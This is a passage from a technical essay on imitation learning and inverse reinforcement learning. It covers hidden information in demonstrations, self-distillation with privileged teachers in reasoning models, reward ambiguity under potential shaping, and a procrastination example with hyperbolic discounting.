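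Their remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, uses much the same procedure as DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden fact and a model that keeps its own actions in its history. Ortega and colleagues point out that its purpose is different. DAgger improves little on cloning once the clone can predict the expert exactly, but the bias from hidden facts remains however large the model and dataset are.

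Recordings alone can't replace the expert. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with the model's action, but the prize may have been somewhere else in that round. Learning from recordings therefore requires assumptions about what is hidden, and Ortega and colleagues leave open how to build those assumptions into training.

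### When experience reveals the hidden fact

A learner may be able to discover the hidden fact from the results of its own actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which the learner can then catch up with the demonstrator. The hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, and the run's history must eventually reveal whatever matters about it. Mistakes must also be recoverable, meaning that the demonstrator could correct any of them with only a limited loss of reward.

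The original door game satisfies neither condition, because each round ends after one door and the prize then moves. Suppose instead that the prize stays behind the same door for 100 rounds. A learner that copies the demonstrator but remembers what it found opens one bad door on average before it finds the prize. It therefore scores 4 points less than the demonstrator, or 0.04 less per round. Its score is 1.96 per round, which is higher than it would get by using the code.

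Swamy and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε be the long-run error of the learner's actions *in histories that the learner produced*, and let u be the loss from one wrong action, as in the bound for DAgger. Over a long run, the learner's average loss per step exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uε, so early mistakes no longer count. For cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of all the errors from the first step on, and they show that the loss is that large in some problems. A clone can predict the demonstrator almost perfectly late in a recording, because the demonstrator's earlier actions have revealed the hidden fact by then. When the clone acts alone, the earlier actions are its own, so they are not evidence of the hidden fact.

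One experiment compared both kinds of learner on five slot machines, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was false. After 2,000 rounds, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The clone also had the full history, but it switched abruptly between success and failure as the two error rates changed.

The odds from the previous example show how such a switch can arise. Suppose the clone is convinced of a wrong machine and the expert plays as before. In each round, the clone's own plays add 0.90 on average to the log odds of the wrong machine over the right one. Feedback that is false 25% of the time subtracts only 0.38. At 15% it subtracts 0.85, so the clone can stay with the wrong machine forever, but at 14% it subtracts 0.91, so the clone eventually abandons it. The clone also did well over a wider range of settings when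 the expert made more mistakes, because the clone's own plays then counted as weaker evidence.

The pattern was similar for a simulated running robot with a target speed that only the expert knew. The learner could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the learner the last five time steps made it perform worse when it was trained by cloning, but caused no sharp decline when it was trained with DAgger. This also helps explain why robots with a memory of recent steps often repeat their own actions, as in the copycat problem.

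Some on-policy methods can learn without an expert who answers questions. In adversarial imitation and some forms of IRL, the learner practises in the environment and compares its behaviour with the recordings. Swamy and colleagues' result covers these methods too.

### What the demonstrator never needs to do

Learning from results isn't enough if the imitator's best way to get missing information is something the demonstrator never does. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fruit pickers who judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot without a sense of touch should turn a doubtful fruit around to see the other side, but no demonstration shows this.

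In a version of an old puzzle, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The demonstrator already knows, so it never listens. A learner that copies it opens a door at random and gets −45 points on average, while one that listens first gets 9.

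Their method, BIG, works in three steps.

1. It uses Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over reward functions from the demonstrations, while allowing for what the demonstrator knew in each of them.
2. The designer names the states in which the learner may explore and gives a prior for what exploring costs. The reward in these states is k times the highest possible reward, with k below 1.
3. The learner trains in a simulator to maximise its expected reward given everything it doesn't know, updating its beliefs about the hidden fact as it acts.

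The second step is necessary because the demonstrations can't show how large the penalty for listening is. IRL might treat every state that the demonstrator avoided as equally bad, and the learner would then never listen. With the true rewards for the gold and the tiger and perfect hearing, listening once and then taking the gold yields 10k + 10. This beats a guess as long as k is above −5.5, so the designer needs only a rough idea of the penalty. But in the experiments with imperfect hearing, k also determined how long the learner listened. As k approached 1, it listened more and found the gold more often, and at k = 1 it listened for ever. In a larger maze seen as images, a middle range of k values produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward, while IRL without the prior began by choosing a door at random.

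Unlike ADVISOR, BIG doesn't need to observe a reward, but it does need a simulator, a prior over the hidden facts and someone who knows where exploring is safe. Vuorio and colleagues also gave it the exact rule for updating its beliefs in all their experiments, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. The method lets an agent learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but the designer has to supply the information that the demonstrations lack.

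### Solutions written with the answer in view

In 2026 the imitation gap became a practical concern for reasoning models because of *self-distillation*, in which one language model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher copy is also given something the student isn't, usually a correct solution to the problem. This removes the need for a larger teacher, but the teacher always has more information than the student.

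Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how the extra information changes the teacher's writing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model different amounts of help with 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time. They then counted how often its responses used ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

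| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They next fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without help, and separately on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students. Its score fell to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5% respectively. The aided responses were correct, but they were written as if by someone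 who already knew where the argument was going, and a model without the solution can't safely write that way.

Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that each AIME has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than three points, and that scores can vary randomly by as much as fifteen points between runs. A fall of 34 points is well outside that range, and scores fell heavily on all four of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks.

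It is less clear what caused the damage. The aided responses had about one-twentieth as many uncertainty words, but they were also only one-seventh as long. Per thousand tokens, the count fell from 14 to 4.7. The student may have done worse because it learned to express less doubt, or simply because it learned to reason more briefly. To test the first explanation, Kim and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words. The score fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their view that expressions of doubt matter, but the penalty also shortened the responses, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

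The result also held with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses. When the teacher could see the full solution, the same model's AIME score fell by about 40%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it slightly. Training on the student's own text corrects for drift, but it doesn't give the student the teacher's information.

### Why it worked in chemistry

In chemistry, the same kind of self-distillation raised scores faster than reinforcement learning and shortened the answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of the tasks. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions come from the same types. The mathematics set has 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests use different ones.

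They checked this by varying the number of mathematics problems in training. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the short responses began to limit its performance. On new problems, it did worst after training on the smallest sets. A student that repeatedly sees the same few kinds of problem can learn to solve them without hesitating, but this doesn't prepare it for other kinds.

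The theory of the imitation gap suggests why. Unlike the location of the hidden prize, a solution follows in principle from the problem, but the student hasn't done the work of finding it. If the questions are all of a few types, the student can learn the procedure for each and reconstruct what the teacher saw, which closes the gap.

Robert and Qader draw a similar rule from robotics, which is that a teacher can safely use extra information if the student can recover it from its own observations. In one driving system they cite, the teacher knew the exact position of everything in the scene, and the student could largely work out those positions from its camera. They also report a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The score was 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra, 59.5 when it saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the method for each step, which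 a student can learn to supply for itself.

### How much of the teacher can be learned

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, work out what the student loses. Let z be the problem and the text so far, R the solution that only the teacher sees, q(a | z, R) the teacher's probability for the next token a, and p(a | z) the student's. Training minimises the average of the divergence Σ q · ln(q / p) over possible solutions. As with the doors, the best student is the average teacher, q̄(a | z) = E[q(a | z, R)]. The divergence that remains is

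E[ Σ q · ln(q / q̄) ] = I(A; R | z)

This quantity is the *conditional mutual information* between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, meaning how much someone who already knows z would learn about one from seeing the other. It is zero only if the solution makes no difference to what the teacher writes next. For the four doors it is ln 3. The averaged distribution is also at least as uncertain as the teachers' distributions are on average, so training on a teacher with hidden information can make the student less decisive.

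*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) uses the same mathematics to divide the total difference between teacher and student into two parts. The first is this mutual information, which the student can never learn. The second is the divergence of the average teacher from the current student, which the student can learn. This second part may be zero even if the teacher is perfect.

For example, suppose a model has to write ten bits and succeeds only if they are all the same. A student that picks each bit at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher that can see the last bit of the student's attempt writes that bit ten times and always succeeds. The student can't see the last bit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so averaged over both cases, the teacher recommends each value with a probability of one half. The student learns nothing from this because it already picks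 bits with those probabilities.

Hossain and colleagues tested where the teacher's information matters by cutting off a small model's attempts at various points and letting it continue with and without the solution. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. An unrelated solution didn't help in either case. The informed teacher's advantage therefore lies mostly in failed attempts, where it depends on a solution the student won't have.

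Standard self-distillation nevertheless spends about 70% of its training on attempts that never reach a correct answer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average score on three mathematics competitions by 3.1 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.0 for one with 4 billion, and 0.1 for one with 8 billion. Larger models recover from more of their own failures, so the solution adds less.

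Their remedy, OASIS, has the student write eight attempts at each problem, keeps the shortest one with a correct final answer and has the teacher score only that. The teacher usually sees one of the student's other attempts, typically an unsuccessful one, instead of a solution. OASIS improved on the original models by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points. It needs far more generated text, about 43 million tokens against 3 million for the smallest model, and a program or person has to check the final answers. It also doesn't teach the student anything directly from its failures, although these show what it still needs to learn.

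Feng and colleagues keep the failed attempts. Their teacher sees the student's complete attempt and learns to find a successful continuation while staying close to what the student would write. On the same three competitions, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score from 38.6 to 48.4, compared with 42.8 for standard self-distillation. A teacher that knows more can evidently be useful if its training also accounts for what the student can follow.

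### Does the teacher only switch thinking on and off?

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li et al., 2026) disputes that these gains come from the teacher's knowledge at all. It points out that standard self-distillation caps each possible token's contribution to the divergence so that no single token dominates. A capped contribution is constant, so it no longer pulls the student towards the teacher.

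Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With a low cap, the third token's contribution is constant. As He and colleagues prove, the update is the same as if the target gave this token 0.08 instead of 0.8. So the student can move away from the teacher while the developer believes it is moving closer.

Without the cap, the student moved closer to the teacher, its responses became shorter and its score fell. With the cap, the student moved further from the teacher, its responses became longer, and the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 26% to 50%. They then trained students *away* from the informed teacher, with a target proportional to p²/q, and a gentler version raised the same model's score to 74%. The score still reached 72% when the teacher saw solutions to unrelated problems. In both cases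 the teacher gave lower probabilities to words such as "maybe", "wait" and "check". They conclude that such teachers act as "thinking switches", which control how much a student thinks and don't teach it what to think.

He and colleagues had turned off their models' long-reasoning mode. With that mode on, Feng and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the same exam before any training, whereas He and colleagues' reversal brought the same model to 41% with the mode off. The method seems to have recovered an ability that the model already had, and it may do much less for a model that has never learned to reason at length. All three models belong to the Qwen family, and Robert and Qader note that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores.

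Longer thinking wasn't enough either. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's, training away from the teacher lengthened the smallest model's responses from about 4,000 tokens to more than 32,000, but its best score was only about two points higher than at the start.

The switch fits policy averaging better than He and colleagues' title suggests. A student that can't work out a solution can't copy its details, because they differ from problem to problem, but it can copy the confidence that comes with having a solution, which is much the same everywhere and so remains after averaging. Hossain and colleagues found that only a relevant solution rescues a failed attempt, but this finding is about what the *teacher* can do, so the student may still pick up little besides the teacher's manner. The switch doesn't explain everything, though, since Feng and colleagues'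 adapted teacher produced a better student than standard self-distillation with the same cap.

In a final experiment, He and colleagues separated the effect of a teacher's greater ability from the effect of extra information. They used a stronger model to teach the 1.7-billion-parameter one. When the teacher saw only what the student could see, the student's average over seven benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 53.6%. It rose only to 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solutions.

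## The two buttons: one behaviour, many possible rewards

A learner that knew the demonstrator's goal could pursue it with its own information and abilities, which would avoid many of the problems of copying actions. But the same behaviour usually fits many goals, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may infer the wrong one.

Suppose a person starts each round in a hall with two buttons. Button a leads to room X and button b to room Y. The person spends a minute in the room, and the round ends. A minute in X is worth 1 point to them, a minute in Y is worth nothing, and pressing either button is worth nothing in itself. So they press a. A program watching them could infer this reward, but it could also infer a reward of 1 for pressing a and nothing for either room. Both rewards give 1 point to every round that starts with a and 0 to every round that starts with b, so watching more rounds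 won't help the program tell which is right.

Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that a leads to Y and b to X. The learner should now press b under the true reward, but if it follows the inferred reward, it still presses a and ends up in Y.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell recognised this difficulty when they defined IRL. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. That set always includes useless rewards. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

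Their remedy is to choose the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This requires a cap on the size of rewards, since otherwise the gap could grow without limit, and a further term can favour rewards with few non-zero entries (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). In the example, if each room's reward must lie between −1 and 1, the widest gap comes from giving X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of −1. The inferred reward would then wrongly imply that the person dislikes Y, when they are indifferent to it.

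Ng and Russell's basic method also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. This excludes a reward for pressing a, so the program would choose the correct button when the wiring is swapped. But it would choose the wrong button if the person had pressed a because b gives a small electric shock.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described the more troublesome kind of ambiguity while working on a different question. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner during training, and they wanted to know which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was to pick any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

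γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. This is *potential shaping*. With a potential of 1 on X and 0 elsewhere, and no discounting, it turns the person's true reward into the reward for pressing a.

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a, go to X | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Press b, go to Y | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Spend a minute in X, round ends | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
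| Spend a minute in Y, round ends | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Shaping adds the point in advance and subtracts it when the person leaves X. Over a whole round, every potential except those at the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, and cancels out. This leaves a constant that is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for every step towards a goal, but loses nothing for steps away from it, can collect bonuses for ever by walking back and forth.

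Swapping the wires does harm, even though shaping preserves the best policy in *every* environment, because the shaping term depends on where a step leads. If the program had stored "1 point for a step into X", the point would have moved to button b when the wires were swapped. Instead it attached the point to button a, which made no difference as long as a always led to X. In a fixed environment, a program can always replace a reward that depends on the next state with one that depends only on the current state and action, by averaging over where the action leads. But that average is calculated from the old wiring, so it can be wrong after the swap.

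### What maximum-entropy IRL settles

*Maximum-entropy IRL* assumes that the demonstrator maximises the return plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how random those choices are. The result is the noisily rational human from before, with λ in place of 1/β:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

V(s), the value of the state, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program searches for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

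This rules out the all-zero reward, which predicts that the person presses each button half the time. It also lets us measure how strong a preference is. If the person presses a in 73% of rounds and λ is 1, then a is worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, more than b. But that point is a difference in Q-values, and a Q-value combines the immediate reward with later rewards. A reward of 1 point for pressing a and a reward of 1 point for spending a minute in X both predict 73%, so the data can't distinguish between them. If the program returns only one, the choice comes from the features the designer supplied or from a default in the algorithm.

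The default may be a bad one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) argues that many of these methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, who considers only the immediate reward of each action. Such a person can't be pressing a for the sake of X, so the methods infer a reward for pressing the button itself. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that behaviour cloning is equivalent to IRL restricted to rewards of the form λ ln π(a | s), which is the myopic choice. A learner with such a reward knows no more about the person's goals than a clone does, so there is no reason to expect it to cope better if the buttons are rewired.

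### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains open when the program knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Two rewards that explain the same policy therefore always differ by potential shaping averaged over next states.

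Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 1,000 states and five actions, the reward consists of 5,000 numbers. The policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 4,000 in total, because the five probabilities add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, one for each state, however much data there is.

In the two-button example, suppose λ is 1 and both pressing b and being in Y have a reward of 0. The formula then gives a reward of 1 − v(X) for pressing a and a reward of v(X) for a minute in X. All four rewards below predict that the person presses a in 73% of rounds.

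| v(X) | Reward for pressing a | Reward for a minute in X | Better button after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | b |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | b |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | a |
| −10 | 11 | −10 | a |

The second row describes someone who hates pressing a but loves X, and the last describes someone who loves the button so much that they put up with the room.

Economists met the same problem earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) attributes the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for *dynamic discrete choice* models. A standard example is a manager who repeatedly decides whether to keep running a bus engine or replace it. In these models, choices look random because each option carries a small private bonus or penalty that the economist can't see, whereas in maximum-entropy IRL they look random because the agent values randomness. Kang shows that under standard assumptions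 about the private bonuses and penalties, both models produce exactly the same behaviour.

Economists usually solve this by fixing the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. For the bus engine this is replacement, whose cost the model takes as given. All the other rewards then follow from the policy. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. To predict the effects of a change, however, the fixed reward has to be correct. In rooms X and Y, the only available action is waiting. An analyst who set the reward for waiting to zero in both rooms would conclude that the reward is for pressing button a.

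### Watching the same person in a second environment

The ambiguity arises because a choice reveals only the sum of an action's immediate and later rewards. A second environment can separate the two by swapping the buttons' wiring, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. Let B be how much more the person likes pressing a than pressing b, and R how much more they like X than Y. With λ = 1, the log odds that they press a are B + R under the old wiring and B − R under the new, so half the sum of the two log odds is B and half their difference is R. If the person switches from pressing a 73% of the time to pressing b 73% of the time, then R is about 1 and B is 0. If they still press a 73% of the time, then B is about 1 and R is 0, which means they like the button itself and are indifferent between X and Y.

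Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if two demonstrators share a reward, and their environments or discount factors differ enough, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. A different discount factor helps because it changes the weight of later rewards. Suppose a second person has the same tastes but gives the next minute only half the weight. Their log odds are B + 0.5R, so they press a 62% of the time if both people like X, and 73% if both like the button. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this case, in which only the discount factor varies, and the case of three experts in three environments.

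*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates "enough" in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change it in the same way. The two wirings leave one such ambiguity. Adding a point to the hall and subtracting one from each room changes nothing under either wiring, because every round includes the hall and one room. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the person would rather stay in the hall, which would matter if someone installed a third button for staying there.

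A second environment that is almost the same as the first helps very little. Suppose that instead of swapping the wires, the electrician introduces a fault that sends the person to the wrong room one time in 20. The log odds change from B + R to B + 0.9R. If the program's estimate of this change is off by 0.05, its estimate of R is off by 0.5. After a full swap, the same error would put R off by only 0.025. When the person chooses one button 73% of the time, it takes about 2,000 rounds to bring the standard error of even one of the log odds down to 0.05.

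A deadline can have a similar effect to a second environment. Someone who knows that the round will end as soon as they press a button has no reason to prefer a if they want to be in X, but still does if they like the button itself. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour at different times before a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time and the value of the final state is known. The demonstrator must also be able to reach every state, and different sequences of actions must divide the time between states in sufficiently different ways.

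### When the ambiguity does harm

As long as the wiring stays the same, a learner with the wrong reward still presses button a and ends up in X, which is what the person wants. More generally, Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The ambiguity is harmless here because every reward that fits the behaviour leads to an equally good policy.

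*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) turns this into a test for choosing data. A source of data is good enough for a given use of the reward if any change to the reward that would leave the data the same would also leave that use unaffected. By this test, watching someone under the old wiring is enough for choosing a button under the old wiring, but not for choosing one under the new wiring.

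Unfortunately, people often want to use IRL in situations that have changed. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so a model that has captured only the old rules will mispredict the new policy's effect.

The same concern arises in traffic planning. Suppose nearly all commuters cross a river by a bridge that saves them five minutes. A reward for saving time explains this, and so does a reward for using the bridge. If roadworks then add ten minutes to the bridge route, the first reward predicts that commuters will leave it and the second that they will stay. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review IRL and imitation learning for travel behaviour and warn that a reward can reproduce today's trips without predicting how people would respond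 to a toll or a closure. They find good evidence that the methods work at the scale of real road networks, but little evidence from actual interventions or from transferring a reward to another network. A flexible reward can also absorb things that aren't preferences, such as congestion, missing alternatives or errors in recorded positions. Testing on held-out trips doesn't expose this, because those trips come from the same network.

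### Trade-offs that the demonstrator never faces

Some ambiguity comes from what the demonstrator avoids and has nothing to do with shaping. In Christiano's example, H quickly builds a perfect tower of blocks every time. This doesn't show how much quality H would give up to finish sooner, or whether H would prefer a tall tower or a stable one if it couldn't have both.

Suppose the reward is h points for each block plus s points if the tower stays up. H always builds a ten-block tower that stands, which is the best result under any positive h and s. The learner is clumsier, so its ten-block towers stand half the time and its six-block towers 95% of the time. The tall tower is worth 10h + 0.5s on average and the short one 6h + 0.95s, so the learner should build the short one if standing is worth more than about nine blocks. H's towers provide no information about how many blocks standing is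 worth, because H never had to give up one for the other.

The identifiability theorems seem to avoid this problem only because they assume that the program has the probability of every action in every state. A noisily rational builder occasionally chooses a bad tower, but if that tower is worth 20 points less than the good one and λ is 1, this happens about once in 485 million towers. A real dataset will therefore contain nothing about the choices that a competent demonstrator finds easy, and those may be hard for a less competent learner. Similarly, the drifting driver's recordings never show how to recover from the verge. The tower is a harder case, because someone could supply the correct steering angle for a van that has left the middle of the road, but the program lacks even a definition of a good outcome for a wobbly tower.

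### Imperfect demonstrators

A less skilful demonstrator can therefore be more informative, provided the program knows that the demonstrations are imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to narrow down the *feasible reward set*, which is all the rewards consistent with what people did. Each demonstrator comes with a stated limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The program rules out every reward under which a demonstrator would have exceeded their limit. As long as the stated limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The set is sure to shrink if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time in situations that nobody else has shown.

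A group of demonstrators can provably suffice to infer the reward even if none of them is close to optimal. In one test, a traveller had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The test measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators often do, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

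The same approach worked less clearly on a small language model that had to answer arithmetic questions by calling five tools. Each demonstrator knew one tool and made wrong calls to the others. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

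The approach depends on the stated limits, which the developer has to tune if they are unknown. A constant reward is also never ruled out, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy, such as the language model before fine-tuning. They can also add information about how much better one demonstrator is than another. But they aim to recover the set of rewards that a *perfect* demonstrator would leave in the same environment, and for the two buttons that set includes both the reward for being in X and the reward for pressing a.

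### Faster learning and simpler rewards

Other recent work reduces the number of demonstrations that IRL needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove a bound on how much further the learner's behaviour diverges from the expert's than it would with the best possible weights. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and it holds even if no choice of weights matches the expert exactly. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so 100 times as many demonstrations made them ten times smaller rather than 100 times.

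The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but this error includes only differences that affect the learner's behaviour. If one feature records that the person pressed a and another that they were in X, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change behaviour under the old wiring. The move adds nothing to the measured error, so faster learning doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

A program can also narrow the choice by assuming that the reward has a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change over time. This leaves even more rewards to choose from, because each state can have a different reward at every moment. One of their methods finds the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the task, fits a single reward to as long a stretch as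 possible, and then starts a new stretch. Another method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible. In several grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret than those from existing methods and transferred better.

Preferring simpler rewards is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice between "1 for being in X" and "1 for pressing a", which are equally simple. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which reward to pick from the set.

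*Adversarial IRL* relies on a different structural assumption. It trains a discriminator whose score is the sum of a reward for the current state and a shaping term, in the hope that training will separate the two and the reward will transfer. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. Few real tasks meet all four, and Kang explains how the ambiguity can return when any one of them fails.

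A program can keep several possible rewards instead of picking one. In their Bayesian version of IRL, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give every possible reward a probability. If "likes X" and "likes pressing a" start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after 1,000 rounds under the old wiring. This uncertainty is useful once the wires have been swapped. Both buttons then have an expected reward of 0.5, so the program can detect its uncertainty about what the person wants and that it should ask.

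### What to ask

The missing information here is in the demonstrator's mind, not in the learner as it is with the evaluator gap. Reading the learner's reasoning might reveal that it is pursuing the button, but wouldn't show that this is a mistake. Direct supervision can correct the mistake if someone sees the learner walk into Y after the swap and gives it a low score.

Comparisons help only if they separate things that normally go together. If the person compares complete rounds under the old wiring, they choose between "press a, then X" and "press b, then Y", which is the choice they were already making. Shaping adds the same amount to every round that starts in the hall, so these comparisons can't reveal it. The comparisons that misled the feeding robot had a similar fault. A useful comparison breaks the usual pairing, with rounds such as "press b, then X" and "press a, then Y". The person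 can judge such rounds even if none has ever taken place. Similarly, asking H to choose between a shaky tower of ten blocks and a steady one of six reveals something that a million perfect towers wouldn't.

Questions in plain language can cover more topics, but the answers are harder to use. To learn from a remark such as "I'd like a good solid tower", a program needs a model of how H thinks H's words relate to H's goals, and nobody can observe that relation directly. Christiano considered this much more complicated than maximum-entropy IRL.

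Choosing the environment avoids the need to interpret words. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh, who showed that watching someone in several suitably chosen environments can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant. An experimenter would choose environments in which the remaining candidate rewards would lead to different actions, as they do when the wires are swapped. This is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a public road. The demonstrator also has to know about the change. A person who hasn't heard about the new wiring will keep pressing a, and a program that treats this as an informed choice will infer that they like the button.

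## The procrastinator: telling goals from mistakes

The person in the hall with the two buttons knew what they wanted and acted sensibly to get it, but people often don't. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each morning she means to start but doesn't, until she finally writes it on the ninth day. A program watching her might infer that she values her free time more than the paper, or that she wants to write the paper but keeps failing to act on her plans. If she simply prefers leisure, an assistant should keep her diary free of writing, but if she is a procrastinator, that is the opposite of what she needs.

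### Why waiting looks like not caring

Steinhardt and Evans work through this case in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Alice loses 1 point on the day she does the work, and the finished paper later earns her R points, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. Someone who planned perfectly would write the paper on day one or never, because waiting gains her nothing. The usual model assumes that people choose rationally with some random noise, so under it each day of waiting is evidence that R is small. In a simulation, after six days of waiting, a program using this model assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the point she would lose by writing it. When she did the work on the last day, the estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only with a lot of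 random noise.

A program whose model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting* never became confident that Alice didn't care. Under this kind of discounting, something good or bad that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 and the benefit arrives the day after the work. If we ignore the tiny penalty for delay, Alice faces these options every morning.

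| Plan | Cost of the work | Value of the paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write today | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Write tomorrow | −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Write in two days | −0.33 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Never write | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Writing tomorrow looks best, so she waits. On the ninth morning she can no longer put it off, so she writes, because a value of 0.25 is better than nothing. Ordinary discounting by a factor γ can't produce this pattern, because it makes tomorrow's plan worth exactly γ times today's. If the paper is worth writing, she would write it immediately.

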